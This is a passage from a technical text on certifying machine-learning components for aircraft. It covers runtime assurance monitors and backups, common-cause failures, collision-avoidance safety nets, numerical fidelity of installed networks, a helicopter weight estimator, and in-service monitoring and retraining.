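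An atom can also have a large reliance score but no effect on where the landing network puts the corners. This could happen with an atom present equally in all 256 patches, because the network's final step compares patches with one another, and adding the same amount to every patch's score does not change the result.

Engineers can test an explanation by deriving a prediction from it that could turn out false. The most direct test is *ablation*, in which they remove one atom from the calculation and measure how far the predicted corners move. If the network relies on threshold markings, removing that atom should make the corners much less accurate, while removing the style atoms should hardly matter. Valentin and colleagues leave this experiment to future work, so their study shows which atoms have substantial weight in the formula but not which ones cause the network's answer.

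Engineers can test whether an atom's name is right by changing the image. If they paint over the threshold markings, an atom named for those markings should disappear from the painted patches. If they add haze, it should remain until the markings are no longer visible. They should also look for the atom in images without a runway. If it appears on the stripes of a car park, for example, its name is too narrow. A fifth source of images, preferably real camera footage, would test whether the content atoms are as independent of style as they appear.

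Engineers can also test an analysis method on a network with a known habit. The landing network has to use the coloured square to choose between parallel runways, and a sound analysis should reveal this to analysts who haven't been told. The team excluded the patch with the square from its analysis, but information from the square must still reach other patches, or the network couldn't pick the right runway. Engineers could also train a network to use a false clue, then ask colleagues who don't know the clue to find it. If the colleagues fail, then finding no such habits in the real network is only weak evidence that it has none.

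## Limiting the harm a wrong output can do

Neither tests nor proofs can rule out every wrong output. Cofer (2023) describes an analysis of a Boeing collision avoidance network. The network always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but did not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. Developers can correct such a fault once they find it, but they cannot know that no others remain. They can also design the rest of the aircraft so that a wrong output does little harm.

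*Runtime assurance* means monitoring a component in operation and switching to a trusted backup when a limit is about to be broken. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) accepts that a learned component "may still contain surprises" and relies on the surrounding design to keep those surprises from affecting safety. The safety claim then depends mainly on the monitor, the switch and the backup, which can be simple enough for conventional assurance.

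### The parts of the system

Suppose a neural network uses a camera to steer an airliner along a taxiway, and the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline. A 2021 standard from the industry standards body ASTM, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (F3269), gives a general five-part design for such a system. ASTM wrote it for drones but expects parts of it to suit crewed aircraft.

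1. The *complex function* is the part without accepted assurance evidence, in this case the steering network.
2. The *input manager* collects data for the trusted parts and checks them for consistency, for example by comparing GPS movement with wheel speed.
3. The *safety monitor* compares the aircraft's position and heading with set limits.
4. The *switch* passes on either the network's commands or the backup's.
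5. The *recovery function* is the trusted backup, which in this case brakes the aircraft to a stop.

Everything except the complex function must meet the development assurance level (DAL) that the safety assessment requires. ASTM presents runtime assurance as an alternative or an addition to assurance during design. *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020) also treats it as an alternative. EASA, however, would not lower the network's own DAL because of runtime assurance.

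### Leaving enough time to recover

The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches the limit. F3269 therefore distinguishes the limit from the *trigger threshold* at which the monitor switches to the backup. To set the threshold, designers add up the time needed to read the sensors, detect the problem, start the backup and make the aircraft safe.

Suppose the aircraft taxis at 10 metres per second with its nose pointing 6° away from the centreline. The delays before braking total one second, and the brakes slow the aircraft by 2 metres per second squared. If it keeps its heading while it stops, then:

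sideways drift = (speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)) × sin(heading error)

= (10 × 1 + 10² ÷ 4) × sin 6° ≈ 3.7 metres

The monitor must switch by the time the aircraft is 4.3 metres from the centreline. With a heading error of 12°, the drift is 7.3 metres and the threshold shrinks to 0.7 metres, so the threshold should change with the heading. At 20 metres per second and 6°, the aircraft drifts 12.5 metres, so no threshold can keep it within the limit. The designers would have to restrict the speed or provide a backup that steers.

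F3269 uses *coverage* to mean the conditions in which the monitor can detect a problem and the backup can still resolve it. Outside those conditions, the aircraft depends on the learned component again.

### What the monitor can check

A monitor can examine what goes into the network, what comes out of it, or what the aircraft is doing.

| Check | Example | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The image differs greatly from the training images | Snow, a dirty lens, a broken camera | Wrong answers on ordinary-looking images |
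| Outputs | The estimated position jumps 20 metres in a tenth of a second | Impossible or inconsistent answers | Wrong answers that look plausible |
| Aircraft's state | Other instruments place the aircraft near the taxiway edge | Any error that pushes the aircraft towards a limit | Errors those instruments cannot detect, or detect too late |

A monitor can recognise unfamiliar images by reducing each one to a list of numbers and measuring how far that list lies from those of the training images. It rejects images beyond a chosen distance. Paul and colleagues, whose runway alignment system uses filters of this general kind, acknowledge that a network can still get a normal image wrong if it was not trained on a similar one. They add that, without other information, it is usually impossible to tell during operation whether the network's output for such an image is correct.

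The network's own confidence is a poor substitute for a check on its output. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network to mark points on a runway and predict the uncertainty of each one. They warn that on unfamiliar images the network may be highly confident and badly wrong. They therefore added an output check that can be applied to the four runway corners. It is adapted from GPS receivers, which compare redundant satellite signals to find a faulty one.

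1. The network marks the corners and gives an uncertainty for each.
2. Ordinary software finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit those marks, using the runway's known dimensions.
3. It calculates where the corners should appear from that position.
4. It compares these points with the network's marks, giving less weight to uncertain ones, and rejects the result if the mismatch is too large.

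Four corners give eight image coordinates, and position and orientation take six numbers to describe, so only two independent comparisons remain for checking the marks. These will often reveal one badly placed corner. However, if all four marks fit a runway seen from the wrong place, the mismatch is zero. This could happen if the network marked a parallel runway of the same size. Adding more points on the runway helps detect scattered errors, but it cannot detect marks that all fit the same false position.

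### When the monitor fails along with the model

Suppose a detector is wrong once in 1,000 demands and its monitor misses 1% of those errors. If the two fail independently, the chance of an undetected error is:

10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ per demand

Now suppose that a tenth of the detector's errors come from conditions that also defeat the monitor, such as fog that hides the same feature from both. The monitor misses all of those errors and 1% of the rest:

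10⁻³ × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per demand

The result is about eleven times worse. Even if the monitor caught every other error, the result would only fall to 10⁻⁴. To stay within twice the figure for independent failures, the designers would have to keep shared errors to about 1% of the total.

When a single cause makes several components fail together, engineers call it a *common-cause failure*. A monitor is especially vulnerable if it uses the same camera as the detector or learned from the same images. Paul and colleagues use three cameras, but a gap in the training data would affect all three networks if they run the same model. They require the flight management system to announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. Read literally, this rule would raise no alarm if two networks made the same mistake and outvoted the third.

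Showing that a monitor catches 99% of a detector's errors also takes a lot of evidence. By the rule for error-free runs, testers need 299 detector errors, all caught, for 95% confidence. If the detector makes one error per 1,000 demands, they need about 300,000 demands to see that many. Testers can save time by introducing faults deliberately, but then they measure only how well the monitor catches the faults they thought of.

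### Why perception is hardest to protect

A monitor works best when it has a trustworthy measurement to compare with a limit. *Control barrier functions* illustrate this. They are formulas that restrict how quickly a system may approach a boundary. If h is the aircraft's height above a permitted minimum and α is a constant that the designers choose, the rule is:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

With α = 0.1 per second, an aircraft may descend at up to 100 feet per second when it is 1,000 feet above the minimum, but at only 10 feet per second when it is 100 feet above. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flight tests of this method on an F-16. The system supervised a human pilot and enforced limits on altitude, g-forces and position, changing the pilot's commands as little as possible when they became unsafe. The same system could supervise an AI controller, because these limits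 concern the aircraft's own motion, which conventional instruments measure.

The obstacle detector has no equivalent check. If it reports an empty runway, a monitor can confirm that the aircraft is at the right height and speed, but neither shows whether there is a truck ahead. The monitor would need its own way of finding trucks, and another camera with another neural network might miss the same ones. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) favour guarding learned components with simpler, better understood systems, but recognise that these guards often need machine learning themselves to perceive their surroundings.

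A different kind of sensor can still help. A radar that found 90% of the obstacles the camera missed would cut the misses tenfold, even though it would be too unreliable to use alone. This could be enough when the crew are also looking out, but it would not be enough to meet the limit for catastrophic failures.

Designers can also make the backup allow for perception errors. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), a network in a simulated taxiing task assigns each image to one of 15 combinations of sideways position and heading. The method produces a set of combinations, rather than just the most likely one, that should include the true combination with a chosen probability. A *shield* permits only commands that are safe for every combination in the set. The set is larger for difficult images, so the shield permits fewer commands. The probability is reliable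 only if the images in operation resemble those used to calibrate the method, so heavy snow could invalidate it.

Another taxiing simulation, in *GUARDIAN* (2026), uses a position estimator and a controller that are guaranteed to keep an aircraft on the runway from most starting positions in normal conditions. Small malicious changes to the estimator's input could still push an aircraft without a filter past the safety limits. A monitor that relied on the same estimate might not detect the danger, so checking the aircraft's state protects against perception errors only if the state comes from another source.

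### Results from taxiing and flight trials

The closest match to the invented taxiing example is a demonstration by Collins Aerospace. Cofer reports in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that it followed the 2017 edition of F3269 and used several dissimilar monitors. Collins built an earlier version on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform and simulated a defect in the learned component, and the monitors intervened and kept the system safe. The demonstration supports the claim that the design can contain a known defect, but it doesn't measure how often the monitors would catch errors a network makes by itself.

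For the same kind of task, He and Schumann combine runtime monitoring with statistical analysis of a centreline-tracking network, aiming to meet EASA's objectives. The landing check by Valentin and colleagues has less operational evidence because they evaluated it on approach images, not in flight.

Thales has flown a drone with a related design. A neural network generates a path every second to follow a moving car, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Bets On Hybrid AI For Future Automation*. A second, highly assured computer rejects any path that exceeds the drone's performance or conflicts with a database of obstacles. This computer also stores paths for ending the flight safely. Baptiste Lefevre of Thales put the reliability of an AI system below 99% and the acceptable probability of a catastrophic failure at one in 10 million or less. If both figures apply to the same occasions, the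 checker must miss no more than one in every 100,000 dangerous paths.

The design suits this task because a conventional program can check a proposed path but could not easily produce a good one. The check still depends on the database. If a new crane is not in it, the computer will accept a path through the crane.

At NASA Langley, Ancel (2024) reports drone flights in which the safety functions ran independently of the unassured autopilot and assessed risk in real time. The system could start a contingency manoeuvre automatically or leave the pilot to start it.

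### Keeping the original table for the hard cases

Collision avoidance networks are unusual because the table they replace already contains the right answers. Engineers can therefore find a network's errors before flight and store corrections for them, instead of trying to recognise errors in the air. The network and its stored corrections are together called a *safety net*.

#### The hybrid design of 2021

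Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, divided the range of encounters into boxes whose corners are points in the original table of advice. For each box, a solver tried to prove that the network could give only advice that the table gives at one of the corners. If the proof failed, they stored that part of the table. In flight, a checking program looks up the current box and uses the stored table if it has an entry for that box, and the network otherwise.

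The guarantee covers every position inside a box, including those between table entries. It is slightly looser than exact agreement because, when the corners of a box give different advice, the network may choose any of the options they give. In 87% of the boxes, the corners all give the same advice.

In the proofs, a fast solver settled the easier boxes in about 15 minutes, but slower solvers needed 48 to 63 hours for the rest. Damour and colleagues reduced the number of boxes from almost 37 billion to 304,000 by fixing both aircraft's speeds and considering only aircraft already at the same height. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports that the design's networks take up roughly 122 to 218 megabytes and its stored table extracts at most 162 kilobytes.

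#### The 2026 safety nets

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, published in August 2026, uses a simpler construction on two open-source systems based on early ACAS X prototypes, one giving horizontal advice and the other vertical. The team trained the networks on every point in the tables, then ran them on the same points and stored the correct advice wherever a network was wrong. It kept no separate test data because the networks only had to reproduce a known table.

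| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Points in the tables | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Average time per answer on a desktop processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

The answers come fast enough, because the system needs only one per second. A less accurate network requires more corrections, but the result is just as correct at the table points.

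The guarantee applies only at those points. Between them, the system uses the nearest point, whereas the original systems interpolate between the scores of several points. If the horizontal table's 41 bearing angles are evenly spaced, they are 9° apart, and the nearest can be up to 4.5° off. At a distance of 10,000 feet, that is an error of about 785 feet in the intruder's sideways position. Damour and colleagues' boxes avoid this weakness but need much more computing.

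At the published sizes, the neural network adds complexity without saving memory. The team compares its results with the 4 GiB needed for a full ACAS X table, but its two test systems are far smaller. Since these safety nets reproduce only the best advice at each point, a plain list with one byte per point would give the same advice. The list would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than the safety nets take. The team estimates that tighter storage would reduce the vertical safety net to 20 MiB, and compression could matter more for the full standards, which have many more states.

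The team argues that its method satisfies EASA's demand for a generalisation bound because every point in the table has been tested. The argument is good when there is a finite table, but it does not apply to the runway finder, which has none.

### The FAA's three questions

The FAA wants research on runtime assurance to answer three questions.

#### Was the monitor's model designed correctly?

The monitor's software can meet a specification that is wrong. In the taxiing example, suppose a wet surface halves the braking. The monitor switches when the aircraft is 4.3 metres from the centreline, and the aircraft then drifts another 6.3 metres. It ends up 10.6 metres from the centreline, beyond the 8-metre limit, even though every part worked as designed.

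Engineers can look for such mistakes with a hazard analysis of the whole system. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) applies one to a neural autopilot flying in formation, to identify the safety constraints that the runtime assurance must enforce. Independent review also matters. The algorithm printed by Valentin and colleagues rejects a result when the probability density of the mismatch is high. For four corners, this would reject the most consistent marks and accept the worst. They probably meant the cumulative probability, which rises with the mismatch, and their program may well be correct. But a reviewer who checked the flight code only against the printed algorithm would miss this error.

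#### Why not use the backup all the time?

The backup usually does less than the system it replaces. Braking to a stop protects a taxiing aircraft but doesn't get it to the gate, and switching to stored paths ends the drone's mission. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to the approach, because the safe controller doesn't have to do everything the advanced one does.

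If a backup can do the same job equally well, the FAA's question has no good answer and the manufacturer should leave out the learned component. This applies to the small safety nets unless better compression makes the network worthwhile. If the backup is more limited, the aircraft must be able to tolerate losing the function each time the system switches to it.

#### How sure is the guarantee?

No single confidence figure applies to all backups. Engineers can develop a simple backup to the required DAL and analyse its hardware failures as usual, but its safety guarantee holds only for certain starting conditions. For example, climbing away is a good backup high on the approach, but after touchdown the aircraft may be too slow to take off again and still needs steering. The runway alignment system would therefore need a second trustworthy way of finding the centreline.

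A backup can also fail unnoticed while idle. If it fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and maintenance staff test it every 100 hours, it is broken for about 5 × 10⁻⁴ of the time on average. That is acceptable for some functions but not for others, and more frequent tests reduce it.

An FAA-funded project that ran from September 2021 to September 2024 examined runtime assurance and *contingency management*, which is how a system responds after something goes wrong. Its final report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), concludes that safety-critical uses need significant advances in assurance and certification, including better ways to manage uncertainty in models. It recommends new AI-specific standards and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with these systems. The FAA's questions therefore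 remain open in general, though a designer can answer them for a simple case like an altitude limit.

### Needless switching

A cautious monitor will sometimes interrupt a system that is working correctly. Suppose the detector is wrong once in 1,000 demands, and its monitor catches 99% of the errors but also rejects 1% of the correct outputs. In 100,000 demands, the monitor catches 99 errors and raises 999 false alarms, so about 91% of its interventions are unnecessary.

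Each intervention carries its own risk. Suppose the backup manoeuvre goes wrong once in every 10,000 uses. The table compares two monitor settings over 100,000 demands.

| | Moderate setting | Sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Errors missed | 1% | 0.5% |
| Correct outputs rejected | 1% | 10% |
| Expected harm from missed errors | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Expected harm from the backup | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Total | 1.1 | 1.5 |

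The sensitive monitor misses half as many errors but makes the aircraft less safe overall. Waiting for several suspicious outputs in a row would reduce the false alarms but use up time needed for recovery.

The 2017 edition of F3269 warns that nuisance triggers undermine users' confidence. It also suggests treating repeated recoveries in one flight as a sign that the complex function is not working properly. After a recovery, the system can return control to that function or keep the backup in charge for the rest of the flight. If it returns control too readily, it may switch back and forth as the same problem recurs.

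### The pilot as backup

F3269 allows a person to act as the recovery function. A pilot can handle situations that nobody programmed for, but the recovery time then includes the time the pilot needs to notice the problem, understand it and take over.

An aircraft rolling along the runway at 60 metres per second after touchdown, pointing 2° away from the centreline, drifts about 6 metres sideways in three seconds and 21 metres in ten. A runway 45 metres wide has only 22.5 metres on each side of the centreline. A warning that waits for ten cycles of disagreement uses up part of the time the pilot has to correct the heading. The wait is one second at ten cycles per second, but ten seconds at one cycle per second. After a ten-second wait, a pilot who took three seconds to react would be too late to keep the aircraft on the runway.

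Paul and colleagues classify a failure of their system as potentially catastrophic both with and without a supervising pilot. This is prudent, because a pilot who can override the system may not do so in time.

Pilots also need an independent view of the situation. In clear weather, they can look at the runway and see that the guidance is wrong. In thick fog, when camera guidance or a similar aid would be most useful, they may have no way to check it. Analysts should therefore count on pilots to catch errors by looking outside only in conditions where they can see.

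The FAA stresses that pilots need to understand well how automation works and malfunctions, and that AI malfunctions differently from a person. A network might follow the centreline perfectly for months and then follow a line of fresh tar. A human colleague who steered that well would be unlikely to make this mistake, so experience with people does little to prepare a pilot for it. Training can include known failures, but a pilot who has seen hundreds of correct landings and many false alarms may still hesitate when an alarm is real.

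## Installing the model, updating it and letting it learn

Most of the tests and proofs described so far apply to a network running on its developers' computers. The aircraft's computer is different and usually slower, and the same network can give slightly different answers on it. Engineers therefore have to show that the installed model is close enough to the tested one, and show it again whenever they change the weights.

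### How installation changes the answers

A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 after each addition and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds that to 101. Both orders are valid, but training software and flight software often use different ones.

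Some processors also have a *fused multiply-add* instruction, which multiplies two numbers, adds a third and rounds only once, at the end. On the three-digit computer, 1.01 × 1.01 is 1.0201, which rounds to 1.02, so subtracting 1.02 leaves 0. The fused instruction skips the first rounding and leaves 0.0001.

These effects are tiny with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant digits, but engineers may choose smaller formats to save memory and time. An 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values. If these cover the range from −2 to 2, they are 1/64 apart, and the weight of 1.548 from the earlier training example becomes about 1.547. Compression goes further, for example by deleting weights close to zero. Since this changes the function itself, developers should compress a network before its final tests.

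A small numerical difference usually has a negligible effect on an estimated position. It matters more in a system that picks the option with the lowest score, as the collision avoidance networks do. If "weak left" scores 0.50001 and "weak right" scores 0.50002, a change in the fifth decimal place can reverse the advice.

Large networks often need special chips, which add their own rounding. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues, 2025) uses an open chip design that multiplies matrices. The chip multiplies 8-bit numbers, adds the products in 32 bits and reduces the totals to 8 bits. Keeping only the lowest 8 bits would turn a total of 300 into 44, so developers have to scale the totals down first.

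A compiler turns the network into instructions for the chip. The usual compiler transforms the calculation so many times that engineers struggle to trace the instructions back to the network. Faure-Gignoux and colleagues wrote a simpler compiler that saves the output of each stage for checking. They have used it to run a small image classifier on simulators of the chip, which is a less demanding test than running a runway finder on a flight computer.

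### Showing that the installed model still meets its limits

In conventional avionics, engineers verify software on the computer that will fly, or they justify relying on results from another one. For a neural network, they could repeat every accuracy test on the aircraft's computer. They could also reproduce the training software's calculations exactly, but this is demanding and applies to only one version of that software. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, propose a less demanding method, which allows the outputs to differ by a limited amount.

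They say an installed model *preserves the semantics* if it implements the written description of the trained model and still meets every accuracy limit the trained model met. Showing this takes three steps.

1. The developers measure the trained model's accuracy and note how much room remains before each limit.
2. The engineers calculate how far the installed model's outputs could differ from the trained model's without using up that room.
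3. Testers run both models on the same inputs and check that no output differs by more than the strictest of these margins.

The testers don't need to know the right answers, because they only compare one model with the other.

Valot and colleagues tried this on a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. Its average error was 0.053 and the limit was 0.07, which allowed a difference of up to 0.017 in any output. The strictest limit came from R², the share of the variation in the true weights that the model accounts for. R² was 0.841 and had to stay above 0.83, which allowed a difference of up to 0.008. The table shows the largest differences they found over 4,288 test inputs.

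| Number format | Largest difference from the trained model | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Yes |
| bfloat16 (a 32-bit number cut to 16 bits) | 0.02 | No |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Yes |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | No |

Only the 32-bit version ran on an aircraft-type processor. The smaller formats ran on an ordinary server.

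The margin of 0.008 looks too large. Its formula uses the model's average signed error, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel out. That is valid if installation shifts every output by the same amount. If the shifts vary, the worst case depends on the average absolute error, and the margin falls to about 0.003. The 32-bit version still passes easily, but 16-bit floating point becomes borderline.

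The comparison also covers only the inputs that the testers tried. EASA's guidance confines this check to the test set. Valot and colleagues used the test set for simplicity, but they think it may not be enough and suggest that future work could prove a limit on the difference.

#### What the description has to contain

The result also depends on how precise the description of the trained model is. Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail, each including the one before.

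| Level | What the description adds | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The mathematical formulas | Number formats |
| 1 | The number format, and what happens when a result is too large for it | The order of operations |
| 2 | The order of every addition and multiplication, and the approximations used for functions such as exponentials | How the processor carries out each operation |
| 3 | The processor's registers, fused instructions and rounding direction | Nothing, so the outputs are identical |

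A more detailed description allows a smaller difference between the models, so the trained model needs less room below its accuracy limits.

The team used ONNX, a common file format for exchanging networks between programs. ONNX roughly reaches level 0, but it leaves out important details of some operations and does not define what happens when a number is too large. A working group called SONNX is writing a stricter version for safety-critical systems. Several of the same researchers later objected that specifying every operation so rigidly would rule out hardware-specific optimisations and make the software much slower.

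Once engineers have settled on the description and the permitted difference, DO-178C covers the remaining steps. They put both into the software's high-level requirements, write or generate the code, review it and test it. The tools for generating code are still immature. The team always had to edit the ONNX file before a code generator would accept it. None of the open-source generators it considered could handle the weight estimator, so the team had to rebuild that network by hand in Scade, a modelling tool that generates code.

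### A learned weight estimator for helicopters

In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) take a newer version of this network through requirements, implementation and testing. The helicopter has no sensor that measures its weight, so operators add up the empty weight, crew, fuel and payload, using deliberately pessimistic figures. A better estimate could improve terrain warnings and estimates of the remaining life of mechanical parts. The team, from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA, assumes DAL C.

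#### The model

The network estimates the weight at take-off from 14 measurements, including speed, altitude and engine power. It receives 25 sets of them, taken half a second apart. The main part is a *long short-term memory* (LSTM) cell, which works through the sets in order and updates a memory at each step:

new memory = keep × old memory + add × new content

The network calculates "keep" and "add" from the inputs, and both lie between 0 and 1. In the original design, the new content had no upper limit, so the memory could grow too large for the number format. Calculating "keep" and "add" also required exponentials, which are slow to compute.

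The team replaced these functions with one that turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. The memory can now grow by at most 1 per step, so it cannot exceed 25. But the network is now a different one, because for a total of 1 the original function gives 0.73 and the new one gives 1. The team acknowledges that the change affects accuracy and may require further training. An authority would want accuracy figures for the altered network.

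#### The evidence

| Requirement | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, as a share of maximum take-off weight | Below 3% | 1.9% |
| R² | Above 80% | 84.9% |
| Average error, at 99% confidence | Below 3.15% | Below 2% |
| R², at 99% confidence | Above 76% | Above 82.8% |
| Change in output when the inputs change by the smallest storable step | Below 0.001 | Met with 32-bit floating point and 16-bit integers |
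| Overflow inside the network | None for any permitted input | Ruled out by calculation |
| Same output as the trained model | On every test input | Met in 8 of 9 configurations |
| Running time | Below 1 millisecond | Measured, but worst case not calculated |

The team calculated its confidence figures by *bootstrapping*. It drew errors at random from its 2,110 test results to make 10,000 artificial samples, then measured how much the average varied between them. This method treats the results as independent. If one helicopter contributed many take-offs with similar errors, the true uncertainty is larger than calculated.

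To rule out overflow, the team calculated simple bounds for every layer, like those that solvers start from. These bounds give an upper limit on the numbers the software could have to store.

The accuracy requirement limits the average error but not the largest one. For a helicopter with a maximum take-off weight of 10 tonnes, the average error would be 190 kilograms. In the 2025 study, the earlier version's largest error was about ten times its average. If the same ratio held for the new version, it could sometimes be wrong by nearly two tonnes, which would matter a great deal in a warning system.

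The team ran the network on two types of processor already used in avionics, at 900 MHz and 300 MHz, with several compilers and number formats. The configuration that failed the comparison used fused multiply-add instructions, and a stricter compiler setting fixed the problem. The 16-bit integer versions could match the trained model exactly only if that model had already been converted to 16-bit integers, so the conversion needs its own evidence.

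Running time was not a problem in the measurements, and the loops have a fixed length. A certification project would also have to calculate the worst-case running time, allowing for delays in fetching data from memory and for other programs on the same processor. The study does not cover that calculation, monitoring in service, or a second learned model that detects unfamiliar inputs.

The team stores the weights separately from the code, as *parameter data items*, a DO-178C term for data that change how software behaves without changing the program. The onboard computer verifies the weights' checksum when it starts. Copying the weights can also change their values, because some processors store the four bytes of a 32-bit number in the opposite order from the training computer. If the bytes aren't reordered, 1.0 is read as about 5 × 10⁻⁴¹.

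### Is implementation "entirely traditional"?

The case largely supports the FAA's description for a small network on an ordinary processor. Most of the remaining work is familiar to avionics engineers: requirements, generated code, tests and checksums. The team could omit some of the usual tests of the generated code because its code generator is qualified under an existing standard.

But the model and its implementation are not as separate as the FAA's division implies. Concerns about overflow and speed led the team to change the network, which reopened questions about its accuracy. A conventional software team would rarely have to revise a design because of how a processor handles exponentials. Engineers also need a description of the trained model that specifies even how numbers are rounded, and the common exchange format does not provide one.

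The case provides little evidence about larger networks. A neural network that processes camera images on a specialised chip needs a compiler that engineers can trace and hardware whose vendor will disclose enough detail. The evidence so far supports describing the process as mostly traditional only for small networks.

### What to watch in service

After approval, the FAA would monitor a learned component through the aircraft's *continued operational safety* programme, the existing arrangement for finding and correcting problems in service. The FAA expects developers to consider, from the start, the full range of conditions the component will meet over its life. If conditions later move outside that range, the same programme covers the change, as it would for a conventional system.

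The maker of the runway finder would need to record the network's outputs, the versions of the code and weights, the time and place, and any alarm or pilot takeover. Recording every image may take too much storage, but the system could keep the images around each alarm, plus a random sample to help find problems that the monitor does not detect.

Performance is easy to track when the right answer becomes available later. Engineers can compare the runway finder's position estimates with a precise GPS track after each flight. They could occasionally weigh a helicopter to check the weight estimator. The obstacle detector is harder to check because its misses may go unrecorded.

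#### Deciding when to act

Suppose tests suggest that the runway finder will lose the runway on 1% of approaches, and a fleet flies 2,000 approaches a month. The maker should then expect about 20 losses a month. If nothing has changed, 25 or more will occur by chance in roughly one month in six, so 25 is no reason for alarm. A month with 34 or more would occur by chance only about once in 30 years, so 34 is a reasonable threshold for an investigation.

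If the loss rate doubles, the count will probably pass 34 in the first month. If it rises only to 1.3%, the expected count is 26, and a monthly threshold could miss the change for a year. Engineers should therefore also add up the excess over several months. They should not wait for a trend in dangerous errors. A single unannounced position error of thirty metres in fog would justify restricting or switching off the function while they investigate.

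They can also monitor the inputs, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. The statistical tests used to compare training data with expected operations can also compare this month's images with the approved dataset. In a large fleet, these tests will flag differences too small to matter, so the maker needs to decide beforehand how large a difference must be to matter.

Input checks can miss a change in how the inputs relate to the output. Suppose an operator fits a helicopter with equipment that adds drag. Engine power, speed and altitude stay within their usual ranges, but the helicopter now needs more power at the same weight. The weight estimator would give values that are too high, and only a comparison with the true weight would reveal the error.

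The assumptions in the safety assessment also need monitoring. If service records show that obstacles are more common than assumed, the obstacle detector has to meet a stricter limit.

#### What EASA would ask

EASA calls this work continuous safety assessment. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial essay on the latest concept paper, the risk analysis done before approval is also the starting point for assessment in service. In its paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA suggests asking how an applicant will detect and manage six kinds of problem. The table gives possible answers for the runway finder.

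| Problem | What the maker could check |
|---|---|
| Falling performance | Position errors against the GPS track |
| Data drift (a gradual change in the inputs) | Brightness, contrast and viewing angle against the approved data |
| Unexpected behaviour | Sudden jumps in position, and reports from crews |
| Misuse | Flights at night or in other conditions outside the ODD |
| Cyber threats | Failed checksums and unexplained changes to the weights |
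| Incidents | Recordings from before and after each event |

EASA advises authorities to ask for the monitoring plan before discussing detailed approval routes. It told Halldale that its proposed rules would also require organisations to keep traceable records for oversight and investigations.

### Why each new version needs approval

Monitoring will eventually reveal a fault that developers can correct with more training. Retraining changes weights that affect nearly every output, whereas an engineer fixing conventional software can often change a few lines and show which other functions the change affects.

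The single neuron from the first section illustrates this. One training step raised its output for the inputs 0.8 and 0.1 from 0.70 to 0.80, closer to the right answer of 1. Suppose that before this step it also gave the right answer, 0.25, for the inputs 0.5 and 0.1. The same step would raise that output to about 0.33, so correcting one example would introduce an error in another.

An overall score can hide such damage. Suppose the old runway finder fails on 100 of 10,000 test approaches and the new one fails on 80. The new version may have fixed 60 failures and introduced 40 others. If most of the new failures involve snow, the update could make winter operations more dangerous. Even the overall improvement is uncertain, because if the two versions were equally good, chance would split the 100 changed results at least as unevenly as 60 to 40 about 6% of the time. Developers should therefore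 compare the versions case by case and for each operating condition.

#### Evidence that can carry over

Valot and colleagues keep the weight estimator's code separate from its network's weights, so they can retrain the network without changing the program. They also limit the total size of the weights in each part of the network and design the code to work for any weights within those limits. If an update keeps the new weights within the limits and doesn't change the network's structure, the maker has a good case for reusing the code reviews, most software tests and the timing analysis.

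Evidence about the old model does not carry over to an updated one. The developers have to check any new training data, repeat the accuracy and robustness tests, redo any proofs and compare the trained and installed models again. A monitor that measures how far an image lies from the training images may need a new threshold.

If developers used failures in the old test set to decide what to retrain, they also need fresh test data. They should keep those failures as a separate regression test, which shows whether old faults have returned but not how well the network performs on new inputs.

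The new version can also run in the background on aircraft already in service while the old one stays in control. Engineers then examine the cases where the two disagree. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that the new EASA concept paper allows such "shadow operations" as a way to gather service experience. They work well for a runway finder, because its output can be compared with the true position. They are a weaker test of a steering network, because the aircraft follows the old version's commands and never reaches the positions the new version would have steered it to.

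The FAA wants future methods to include "sufficient and proportional strategies" for assuring a revision, but it has not said what would be sufficient. Approving each version protects aircraft from hasty changes but also leaves known faults in service for longer. Until a fix is approved, a maker can reduce the risk by excluding the affected conditions from the ODD.

### Components that keep learning

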